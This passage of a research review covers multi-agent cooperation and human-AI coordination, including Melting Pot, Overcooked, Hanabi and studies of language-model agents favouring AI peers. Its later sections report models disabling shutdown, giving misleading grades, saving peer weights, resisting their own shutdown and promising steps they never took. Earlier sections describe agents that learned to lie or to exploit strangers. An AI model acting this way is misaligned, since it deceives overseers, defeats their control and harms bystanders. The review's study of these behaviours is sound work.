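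The bots' rewards do not count. An agent can raise its score by cooperating with a bot, but also by taking something from it.

Leibo and colleagues trained several types of agent twice, once on each agent's own reward and once on the group's average reward. Agents trained on the group average generally scored lower. They had practised only with other cooperators, so bots that defected could exploit them. In the river game, however, only agents trained on the group average did significantly better than random players.

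The researchers also measured the bots' rewards, suggesting that these might indicate how an agent would affect people. On average, the bots did better with agents trained on the group's reward than with selfish agents, which supports the prediction that cooperation extends beyond the agents' training partners. But the bots replaced those partners in games the agents already knew, where a clean river helps everyone there. The agents could therefore have benefited the bots by acting as they had in training. It is unclear whether they would still have helped the bots if they had been able to recognise strangers and gain by treating them differently.

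### What won the 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) reports on a public competition that drew over 600 participants. The organisers chose four games and created 51 test scenarios that the entrants could not see. The unfamiliar partners in these scenarios were all bots. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight beat the organisers' best reference agent.

The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot contest defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But they ranked teams by the average reward of each team's own agents, and the winning team found ways to score well that left the bots worse off. Its agents followed rules that people had written for each game. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a game about claiming territory, in which each of the team's agents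 began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from a harmless beam. The agents treated any player that did not perform the sequence as a bot, then hunted the bots they could reach while trying to stay out of range themselves.

Another team wanted its agents to cooperate with one another, but to cooperate only weakly with everyone else or defect against them. In a berry-growing game, its agents were supposed to recognise each other by turning an unpopular shade of blue. The team discovered on the last day that it had confused the codes for red and blue, and its agents did badly in that game.

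Agents that recognized one another could also exploit other players without violence. In some river scenarios, a bot would start cleaning if it saw another player clean. The appendix describes agents that lined up to identify one another, got a bot to start cleaning, and then spent their time eating apples.

People designed the best-documented of these tactics, so these examples are weak evidence of how often training would produce them. But the score rewarded agents that recognised their own side and exploited strangers, so a training process that maximised the same score would also favour such agents if it found that strategy.

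*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found signs of a wider problem, which is that a high rank was poor evidence of cooperativeness. It used labels showing which cooperative abilities each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following conventions, to estimate how likely each entry was to have them. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required none of these abilities, while some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and following conventions. The estimates are uncertain because some of the abilities were needed in only a few scenarios.

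A later contest tested language-model agents with unfamiliar partners in written scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes its measure as the ability to find and use opportunities for mutual gain. Such a gain can benefit the players while leaving someone outside the game worse off.

### Training language models on social dilemmas

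In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models from several families on three two-player games, rewarding each player for its own result. The models became greedy in all three games, although the social habits they started with from human writing and earlier training might have been expected to make them resist becoming selfish.

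One of the games, Trust-and-Split, lets players talk. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values each at 1. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. Together they earn the most if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. The table shows average rewards per round for versions of one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, that received different training.

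| Agent's training | Partner's training | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of both rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of both rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

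Agents trained on the sum of both rewards did extremely well together but were easy to exploit. Advantage Alignment is a training method that produces reciprocity instead. A move's "advantage" is how much better it turns out than expected. Leaving out the discounting of later rounds, the method strengthens each move in proportion to

own advantage + β × (own recent advantages) × (partner's advantage)

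where β sets the strength of the second term. If things have recently gone well for the agent, this term strengthens moves that help its partner. If they have gone badly, it strengthens moves that hurt the partner. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

This reciprocity also influenced new opponents. A selfish agent learned to cooperate when the researchers trained it against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. A selfish agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly, instead learned to lie. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the proposals that followed. However, two of eight Advantage Alignment training runs still produced greedy agents, and training broke down when the researchers applied the same settings to a model from another family.

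In the last row of the table, Advantage Alignment agents took more than their partners when those partners cooperated unconditionally. In another of the games, they earned 134 points while an unconditional cooperator earned 102.7. No human played in these experiments, but such agents might also take more than people who always cooperate, such as a driver who accepts every shift.

#### New games and new partners

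Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a model to imitate examples of cooperation. They used the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five discuss and vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Some rounds multiply these payoffs by up to ten.

A larger model played 10,000 games to produce the examples, with stories about subjects such as climate policy and vaccine sharing. The researchers kept examples in which it cooperated whatever the other team did and gave reasons based on everyone's welfare. They excluded reasoning based on retaliation. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on the examples they kept.

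When one trained agent joined four unmodified copies of the smaller model, the team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2% in versions of the game not used in training. Much of the effect came from persuasion. When the trained agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was only 38%. The trained agent also persuaded models from other families. On its own, it raised cooperation among Llama models from about 65% to 92%.

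The researchers then tested the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Most have to trade, and either side can break a deal. The researchers instructed every agent to exploit others. Unmodified agents completed trades in 21.6% of their encounters, compared with 91.5% for trained agents. Most of the trained agents lived to old age, while most of the unmodified ones starved.

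This is good evidence that cooperative behaviour can carry over to a very different game. But all 100 agents in the successful population were trained copies, so they faced a new game without unfamiliar partners. No human took part in either game, and no bystander in Sugarscape could be harmed by a successful trade. The training examples also included reasons for cooperating, which may have mattered more than the game itself.

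The two studies suggest a trade-off. Reciprocal agents are harder to exploit, but they may take advantage of people who cannot retaliate. Agents that cooperate on principle could treat such people better, but they may be exploitable by a selfish agent, as the agents trained on summed rewards were. A developer who tests only for resistance to exploitation would favour the reciprocal agents.

Testing a model on games similar to its training games can also make what it learned seem more general than it is. Tennant and colleagues trained a language model in 2024 with rewards based on moral principles, and the model's behaviour carried over to other games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too alike to prove that the model had learned anything general.

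### Which schemes leave outsiders undefined

If considerate and careless behaviour towards outsiders earn the same reward, a training scheme does not determine how an agent will treat them. All four ways of producing cooperation have this problem unless the designer includes the outsiders in the scheme or gives them some influence over the agents' results. The table shows how this applies to the driver. It also includes the Melting Pot score, because a developer might use it as a training target.

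| Scheme | Whose results affect the reward | What this means for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | Everyone in the team score | Undefined if the score covers only the agents' work |
| Weight on others' rewards | Everyone with a weight | Undefined if the driver has no weight, however much the agents care about each other |
| Reciprocity in repeated play | The agent, whose partners can reward or retaliate | Undefined if the driver can do neither |
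| Punishment of defectors | The agent, which loses reward when others punish it | Undefined if nobody punishes harm to drivers |
| Average score with unfamiliar partners | The agents under test | Undefined, even if the driver is one of the partners |

Training may still push agents towards harming the driver. The driver delivers more parcels by working an extra hour, so a team score based on parcels rewards the agents for requesting and granting that hour. The agents can therefore learn to exhaust real drivers without the designer telling them to. The Melting Pot score has the same weakness, because agents can gain by taking from a stranger whose losses do not count.

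Adding the driver's losses to the reward would correct this error if the simulator can represent exhaustion, but the reward would still leave out other people. Agents that learn to avoid harming drivers might meet their targets by sending vans past a school as children are leaving, because nothing in their training penalized it.

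## Testing whether the skill carries over to human partners

Even if a developer includes the driver's exhaustion in the reward, the agents will have practised only with simulated drivers. Researchers have tested how well such agents work with unfamiliar partners, including people, mostly in the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. The main obstacle was that agents trained only with each other settled on private conventions that outsiders could not follow.

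### How private conventions form

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show how agents that train together can fail to coordinate with new partners. Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same one, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time, but one pair might settle on the third lever and another on the seventh. If agents from different pairs meet, each is equally likely to favour any of the nine, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do far better if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but training together gives them no reason to choose it.

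Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called other-play, which trains an agent with a copy of itself that sees the game under different labels. One agent's third lever may be its partner's seventh, so conventions based on arbitrary labels stop working. In Hanabi, agents trained this way scored higher with separately trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people.

Hanabi players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour and numbered from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They can give hints from a limited supply, each naming a colour or number and pointing out every matching card in the partner's hand. Three failed plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, good players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning.

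Like human players, AI agents give hints extra meaning in the card game Hanabi, but they use their own codes. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes one agent that used colour hints to mean that its partner could probably discard the fourth card. Another used different colours to indicate which card its partner could play. The agents scored 20 or more when paired with copies of themselves and far less when paired with each other. Some scored almost nothing with any new partner.

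Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how far people go beyond the literal content of hints. They calculated the expected failure rate of the cards people played, given only the hints and the visible cards, and subtracted the actual rate. For example, if a card has eight equally likely identities and only three are playable, its expected failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in that position fail only 40% of the time, the gap is 22.5 percentage points.

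The gap was 26.2 points for pairs of people, 16.4 for people with AI partners and −0.6 for pairs of rule-based agents. People failed on 34.4% of their plays with an agent that gave informative hints without reasoning about what the person would do next, but on 14.4% with one that chose hints to prompt a particular action. A gap does not prove that players share a convention, because a partner who simply points out playable cards also produces a gap. Still, the results support the researchers' warning that tests between AI agents may measure compatibility with other AIs rather than with people.

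An agent can score highly without understanding human conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared people with a series of agents that learned to read progressively more into their partners' actions. The most advanced agent averaged 24.16 points and people averaged 18.52, but people were much better at using hints that touched one card to tell a partner to play another. When the hint named a colour, people's gap on such plays was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for the agent. The people came from an online community that teaches its own conventions, so casual players may rely on those conventions less.

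Fukushima and Puphal also found that blocking one type of play that relied on conventions lowered the agents' score only slightly, because the agents partly conveyed the same meaning through other plays. Blocking several types together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking them one at a time added up to 0.77. If a company bans one private signal between its delivery agents, they may therefore work around the ban by using other signals.

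### Learning from people, or from varied partners

In the research version of Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks the same reward.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, pointed out that success in competitive games is weak evidence that an agent can work with people, because an opponent's mistake helps the agent while a partner's mistake hurts them both. They trained some agents only with other agents, and others with a model that imitated people, built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen layout.

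The agents trained only with other agents did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with a simulated person. The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained on the human model scored significantly higher overall than the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

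The difference was smaller with real people than in simulation, partly because people adapted to the agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained only with each other usually expected everyone to move in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. A team's score can therefore credit an agent for adjustments its human partner made.

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues showed that agents could learn to work with people without any human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately and saves an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new agent then trains with all of these versions, so its partners range from beginners to experts. Paired with a simulated person, the new agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per game. When it trained only with the fully trained versions, the average fell to 4.7.

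The researchers then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with several types of agent. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play, and people preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. It had learned to cope with partners who often stood still, as the human players did. It also used both cooking pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

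### One partner, many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested another approach, which was to train a single agent in many different kitchens. This might force it to learn general ways of coordinating, even without varied partners. Jha and colleagues tested the idea in work they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains an agent with a copy of itself and keeps changing the kitchen. The two methods maximise different averages:

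Fictitious Co-Play: average over partners of score(agent, partner, one kitchen)

CEC: average over kitchens of score(agent, its copy, kitchen)

The first experiment used a small grid game in which two agents had to reach different goal squares. Ordinary self-play agents learned fixed routes, such as one going up and the other going down, which failed when a new partner had learned the opposite. CEC agents trained with starting positions and goals that kept changing, so no fixed route could work. They scored 0.931 with new partners in a layout they had never seen, close to a perfect player's 0.955.

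For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. It starts with only the walls of one of five standard kitchens and places a pot, onions, plates and a delivery point where the cooks can reach them. It then adds more objects, chooses the cooks' starting positions and sometimes rotates the kitchen. It discards any kitchen that matches one of the five originals, which the researchers reserved for testing.

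Jha and colleagues trained the agents for 3 billion steps. When paired with separately trained agents in the five original kitchens, these agents did better than agents that had trained in those kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen scored zero.

Giving CEC agents extra practice in one kitchen helped them there but made them worse in new ones. Varying the partner as well as the kitchen during training, by making the partner act partly at random, lowered the average reward in the five original kitchens from 130.5 to 28.2. This harder training may have needed larger networks and more time.

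Jha and colleagues then tested the agents with 80 people, 40 in each of the two hardest original kitchens. CEC agents scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents, even though the CEC agents had never seen these kitchens. They scored lower than agents trained by a method called E3T, but those agents had practised in the same kitchens with partly random partners.

People nevertheless rated the CEC agents higher than any single-kitchen agents on seven measures, including how well they adapted and how enjoyable they were to work with. The CEC agents also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the CEC agents sometimes lost points by adapting to a person's poor strategy, while E3T agents may have focused more on the score.

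This is the strongest evidence here that coordination skill learned entirely among AI agents can carry over to humans. But it covers only two kitchens and one recipe, and the agents already knew what their human partners were trying to do.

### Generating partners and learning from people

Another way to prepare agents for human partners is to train them with a wider range of simulated ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes GAMMA, a model that learns from recorded games and represents each player's style as a set of numbers. Changing the numbers produces a partner with a new style, so an agent can train with thousands of different partners.

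In a study with 80 people, GAMMA improved an existing method's score from 64 to 88 in a kitchen where players could make onion or tomato soup. The researchers then used a small set of human games to generate partners whose styles were closer to real players'. Agents trained with these partners beat the best earlier methods by 60% in one kitchen and 43% in the other. But the model could not make up for everything missing from its data. When it learned from agents that never used tomatoes, the agent trained with it never learned to use them either.

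*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) develops a mathematical theory for longer relationships, in which people adapt to their partners and already share conventions. The theory assumes that each player has private preferences, that people don't keep following a strategy that serves them badly, and that any two people from the same population can reach an efficient agreement.

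Under these assumptions, an agent needs to imitate people only long enough to learn what its partner prefers. It can then commit to a way of acting and let the partner adapt. The researchers proved that the partner's expected loss can be small if the agent has enough examples of people working together, but the number of examples it needs rises steeply with the length of the imitation phase. They did not test the method with people.

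The theory also includes a measure of harm to the partner, called altruistic regret. It is how far the partner's earnings fall short of what they would have earned under the efficient agreement that is worst for them. Suppose that agreement gives a driver 2 points a day, or 20 points over ten days. If the driver earns only 15 points in ten days with the agent, the agent's altruistic regret is 5. Because the measure uses the worst efficient agreement, an agent can have zero altruistic regret and still leave the driver with a poor deal.

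An agent could also use the same method against its partner. If it knows what a person wants and that the person will adapt, it can commit to a plan that benefits itself. A shift agent might learn that a driver will accept almost anything to keep Sundays free, and then offer free Sundays only if the driver works twelve-hour shifts on Saturdays.

### What a shared score leaves open

In Strouse and colleagues' study, people earned 10 cents for each dish served, and the agents had trained with a reward for each delivery, so even an agent with no concern for its partner would have had reason to help. The researchers caution that their method does not guarantee that an agent will respect its partner's preferences or welfare.

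Even behaviour that looks considerate may only reflect skill. The CEC agents got out of people's way more often than other agents did, and people liked working with them. But collisions during training delayed the soup for both cooks, so the agents had learned to keep clear to avoid delays. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether similar training could produce a machine able to harm unfamiliar people in many different situations.

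People's goals can differ from an agent's even when they are cooking together. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, although onion soup is quicker. A Fictitious Co-Play agent that had practised only with onion-soup cooks spoiled the person's plan. The agent may have failed to recognise the plan or had no incentive to accommodate it, and a shared score cannot show which.

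### When people exploit the agent

Cooperation can also fail because of how people treat machines. In *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), Karpus and colleagues had people play economic games with either another person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with them and were more willing to exploit them. This may depend on culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), also by Karpus and colleagues, found that people in the United States exploited cooperative AI agents more than they exploited humans, while people in Japan treated the two similarly.

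This matters for agents that cooperate only with cooperators. Suppose a human dispatcher replaces the route agent in the delivery game, where each favour takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3. The dispatcher helps the shift agent in a fraction q of rounds, chosen at random. One version of the shift agent always helps, and another copies what the dispatcher did in the previous round. The table shows the average points per round.

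| How often the dispatcher helps (q) | Dispatcher, if the agent always helps | Agent, if it always helps | Each player, if the agent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The copying agent removes the dispatcher's incentive to be selfish by withholding help. That is reasonable when a dispatcher is exploiting it, but it could be dangerous for a driver who refuses an extra hour because of exhaustion. A simple reciprocator would treat both cases as defection.

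Agents might also judge individuals by how people behave on average. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a selfish agent hunts stag only if it expects its partner to do so more than 75% of the time. If people cooperate with machines 70% of the time, an agent that relies on this average will not hunt stag with anyone, including people who would always cooperate. Practising with real people could therefore make an agent less likely to cooperate with them.

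### A test that separates skill from concern

An inspector can separate skill from concern by giving the agent and the person different payoffs. For example, an agent and a person share a kitchen with one pot. The agent earns 2 points if it uses the pot for onion soup. If it leaves the pot free, it earns nothing, but the person can make tomato soup and earn h points. The agent knows both payoffs and that it will not meet the person again. The person cannot reward or punish it, and nothing suggests that anyone else will.

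The inspector repeats the test with different values of h. If the agent values each of the person's points at γ of its own, it leaves the pot free when

γ × h > 2

If the agent takes the pot when h is 4 but leaves it free when h is 10, γ is between 0.2 and 0.5. The inspector should record the two payoffs separately. Otherwise, an agent that leaves the pot free because it values the team's total would look the same as one that does so to raise its own score.

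Two further checks help rule out other explanations. In the first, the inspector also gives the agent every point the person earns. If the agent still takes the pot when h is 10, it probably did not understand the situation or could not act on it, so its earlier choice is weak evidence of whether it cares about the person. In the second, leaving the pot free helps nobody. An agent that still leaves it free may have a habit of getting out of the way, as CEC agents might.

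The inspector can then vary who benefits and whether they can reciprocate. The table shows the behaviour expected from each of the four kinds of cooperation when h is large.

| What the agent has learned | Both earn from the same soup | Only the person gains, but can repay | Only the person gains and cannot repay | Only a teammate agent gains and cannot repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination skill alone | Helps | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help |
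| Conditional reciprocity | Helps | Helps if it expects repayment | Does not help | Does not help |
| Loyalty to its group | Helps | Does not help | Does not help | Helps |
| Concern for anyone affected | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The Overcooked studies tested only the first situation, where all four kinds of agent behave alike. The third situation matters most for the driver. A real agent may have several of these motives, so the inspector should compare how often it helps in each situation rather than look for a perfect match to one kind.

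The test should also include people who have previously exploited the agent. The agent can reasonably stop doing favours for them, but if it has any concern for them, it should still give up 2 points to spare them a loss of 100. Finally, the inspector should compare γ before and after multi-agent training. If γ fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the training made the agent less concerned about people, even if the agent became much better at cooking.

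## Testing whether agents treat humans as outsiders

The one-pot kitchen shows how much an agent values a person's points, but not whether it would value another AI's points more. To test that, researchers can run the same task twice and change only whether they describe the partner as a human or an AI.

### Changing only the partner's label

Suppose an inspector has an agent play the delivery game 400 times. The partner is always the same program, but the inspector calls it an AI in half the trials and a human in the other half. The agent helps the "AI" in 180 of 200 trials, or 90%, and the "human" in 140 of 200, or 70%. The gap is 20 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is

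√(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true gap probably lies between 12 and 28 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

This calculation treats the 400 trials as independent, but ten stories repeated 20 times each provide less information than 200 different stories. If the variance is four times what independent trials would produce, the interval is twice as wide, from about 5 to 35 points.

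Even a real gap may not reflect loyalty. The agent may help whoever it expects to help in return, and expect less from people. It may also reason that another AI will probably make the same choice as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language-model agents to cooperate in games like the delivery game, where they typically defect. If the agent thinks its partner will make the same choice with probability s, its two options are worth:

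help: 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1

refuse: 3(1 − s) = 3 − 3s

Helping is better when s is above 2/3. An agent that estimates s to be 0.8 for AI partners and 0.5 for people will help AI partners and refuse to help people, even though it cares only about its own score.

The wording of the AI label matters too. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a game in which players pay into a shared fund. They told the models they were playing against either another AI agent or themselves. The description changed how much the models cooperated, so an inspector who tests only one description could get an unrepresentative result.

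A one-sided choice like the one in the kitchen rules out both kinds of strategy, because the partner's behaviour cannot affect the agent's payoff. If the agent still gives up less for a "human", it probably values the two partners differently. The inspector also needs some trials with an unlabelled partner to tell whether the agent favours AI systems, discounts humans or does both.

### Agents that divide points between groups

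*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* describes a simulation in which 64 language-model agents played students at the same school. In one condition, the researchers split the agents into two groups at random. In the second, they put all 64 in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human.

Each agent divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns. In one version of the task, column 7 gave both students 12 points, while column 4 gave the first student 15 and the second 9. Agents chose columns near 7 when both students belonged to the same group. The table shows the average column they chose when the first student belonged to their own group and the second to the other group. Lower numbers mean more favouritism towards their own group.

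| What the agents had reason to believe | Favouritism costs the other group more than it gains | Cost equals gain | Cost is less than gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other group consists of agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| The other group consists of humans | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| The task says humans, but the agents' memory says otherwise | 6.34 | 3.05 | 2.82 |

The favouritism disappeared with the human label, so at face value the agents treated humans better than unfamiliar agents. They also favoured their own group least when doing so harmed the other group most, which suggests they gave some weight to outsiders' losses.

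For the last row, the researchers added false notes to the agents' memory suggesting that the other group was not really human. In two of the three versions of the task, the bias returned to at least the level seen between groups of agents. A false statement in the agents' starting profile had a weaker effect, which faded over repeated rounds, while the effect of the false memories persisted. In a small test, the researchers removed the bias by protecting the record of who was human and screening new memories for unverified claims about identity.

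The agents with false memories had treated the other group as they would treat unfamiliar agents, without recognising them as people. The danger for the driver is therefore that the agents may never recognise that a person is involved. A shift agent that sees drivers as employee numbers in a table, alongside vans and software services, might not apply any rules it has about humans.

No real people took part in this simulation, so the agents that doubted the human label were right. The researchers also caution that they studied only simple laboratory tasks. An inspector could test the shift agent more realistically by giving it the data it would see at work, once with a clear statement that the employee numbers belong to people and once without it.

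### Following a wrong majority

Favouritism can also affect whom an agent believes. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer. They tested 12 open models on nine sets of single-answer questions, covering topics including school science, logic and the lengths of lines. They kept only the questions each model answered correctly on its own, then showed it seven scripted peers giving the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the model switched to that answer.

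| Description of the seven peers | Model adopts their wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% |
| AI assistants, in a study that also includes humans | 17.4% |
| Humans, in a study that also includes AI assistants | 11.8% |
| Members of the model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed a wrong AI majority 4.1 points more often than an unlabelled one. They followed a wrong human majority less often than an unlabelled one, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The models therefore trusted AI peers more without clearly trusting humans less. This is milder than parochial altruism, which combines loyalty to one's own group with hostility to outsiders. The models showed much stronger distrust of an arbitrary colour group.

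Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models did not discount humans. Developers train models to take human input seriously, which may override a general distrust of outsiders. Alternatively, the models may have assumed that the unlabelled peers were human, in which case the baseline already measured how they treat people.

The models might also have had a sensible reason to follow the AI majority, since AI systems are often better than people at exam questions. Expected accuracy cannot explain the colour results, though, because a group's colour has no bearing on how well it knows science. In a related experiment, Lei, Wang and colleagues (*Truth or Tribe*, 2026) gave agents fictional personalities and found that they accepted wrong answers more often from peers with similar personalities. The preference largely disappeared when the researchers removed the personality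 descriptions.

Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a wrong AI majority more often when one human gave the right answer than when no human spoke. If six agents approve a schedule and a human dispatcher objects, the agent making the final decision could therefore be more likely to approve it than if the dispatcher had said nothing.

Asking the models to reason before answering reduced conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. The AI and human labels then made no significant difference. This suggests a shallow habit that reasoning can override, at least on questions with a clear answer. Companies that limit reasoning to save money could bring the habit back. The effect was also weaker than in people. In the 1990 experiment on which Soffer and colleagues based theirs, people adopted a wrong answer 32% of the time without group labels, 58% when it came from their own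 group and 8% when it came from another.

### Preferring text that an AI wrote

An agent can put people at a disadvantage without knowing who is human. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two products, two research papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the option with the AI-written description more often than human judges did.

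*AI-AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of the study, explains that a model might prefer AI writing because it is clearer or more informative, which is why the comparison with people matters. Human research assistants usually preferred the human-written product descriptions, which makes that explanation less likely for products. But they chose the abstracts written by GPT-4 about 60% of the time, so the models' preference for those abstracts could partly reflect their quality.

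The published study covered 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films, and used the same five models as writers and as judges.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used this design to test whether each model favoured its own writing. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. But a model chose its own text only about 2 points more often than its general tastes would predict (95% interval −1 to 5). The models appear to share a taste for AI writing, with little or no extra preference for their own.

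Żatuchin also found that the order of the two descriptions determined many choices, so researchers need to show each pair in both orders. The results varied about four times as much as they would have if the trials were independent, so treating each choice as independent made some small differences look far more certain than they were.

An agent that prefers AI-style writing may not be favouring AI authors. The same preference could help a driver who asks a chatbot to write a complaint over one who writes it unaided, though both are human. In a separate experiment on judging creative work, models were even biased against work labelled as AI-made, and more strongly than people were. An inspector should therefore vary the label and the writing style separately.

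### When protecting a peer means disobeying

In these experiments, agents rarely had to break a rule to favour an AI. Researchers have also tested how agents act when following an instruction would lead to another model's shutdown.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The model under test had a routine office task. In one scenario, it graded another model's financial results, which were so poor that an honest grade would trigger a shutdown. In another, it had to clear files from a server that also held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

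The researchers varied what the model knew about its past work with this peer. A record described the relationship as cooperative, mixed or uncooperative, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10. Fortune (2026) quotes Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, as saying that the models learned about the relationship from documents they came across during the task.

Models disabled the shutdown process, gave misleading assessments, behaved differently when they thought nobody was watching, or tried to save the peer's weights. They protected cooperative peers most, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. They resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present.

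Some models, especially the two from Anthropic, openly refused the task instead. Refusing also interferes with human control, but it is less dangerous than a false report because the person in charge knows the task is not done and can give it to someone else.

#### Would they do the same for a person?

A replication with five of the models confirmed that they protected peers and usually did so more when past cooperation had been good. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

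The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, while keeping the record of past cooperation the same. Across the four models tested, the models did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the human. A separate check of their reports showed that the models had almost always understood whether they were assessing an AI or a human.

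This is evidence against a strong loyalty specific to AI systems, but it does not rule out a weaker one. The main part of the replication used 50 runs per condition. With that many runs, the difference between two rates near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 20 percentage points.

The comparison also leaves out cases where an AI's interests directly conflict with a person's. In each version, the agent protected a colleague at the expense of the company that had asked for an honest assessment. Suppose instead that the shift agent is reviewing the route agent, which has been exhausting drivers. An honest report would lead to the route agent being shut down and spare the drivers. An agent that protects AI and human colleagues equally when their interests are separate could still protect the route agent over the drivers.

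#### Did the tests create the behaviour?

Some critics suspect that the models recognised the situation as artificial and acted out the story it suggested. According to the blog post *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, Yujin Potter, a co-author of the original study, responded that "we never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". The study measured the models' behaviour, which could have several causes.

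Newer evidence on self-preservation suggests that recognising a test does not fully explain agents' behaviour. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in 142 scenarios. A simulated person asked each agent to make a decision that could lead to its own shutdown, replacement or restriction. Agents resisted in 26.4% of runs, ranging from 4% to 64% by model.

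Zhang and colleagues could read the private reasoning of three models. In that reasoning, two of the models described almost every run as a test, yet one resisted in 29% of runs and the other in 48%. In a separate check, telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced resistance only from 68% to 60%. These results do not show what a model would do in a real company, because a model that detects a test or is told about one might still play the role the scenario seems to call for.

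The agents' own explanations are weak evidence of motive. In the runs where agents resisted, their words matched their actions only 43% of the time. In 35% of these runs, they promised to take the requested step and never did. Someone reading only the conversation would mistake many of these cases for obedience.

### Loyalty, reluctance to harm or imitation?

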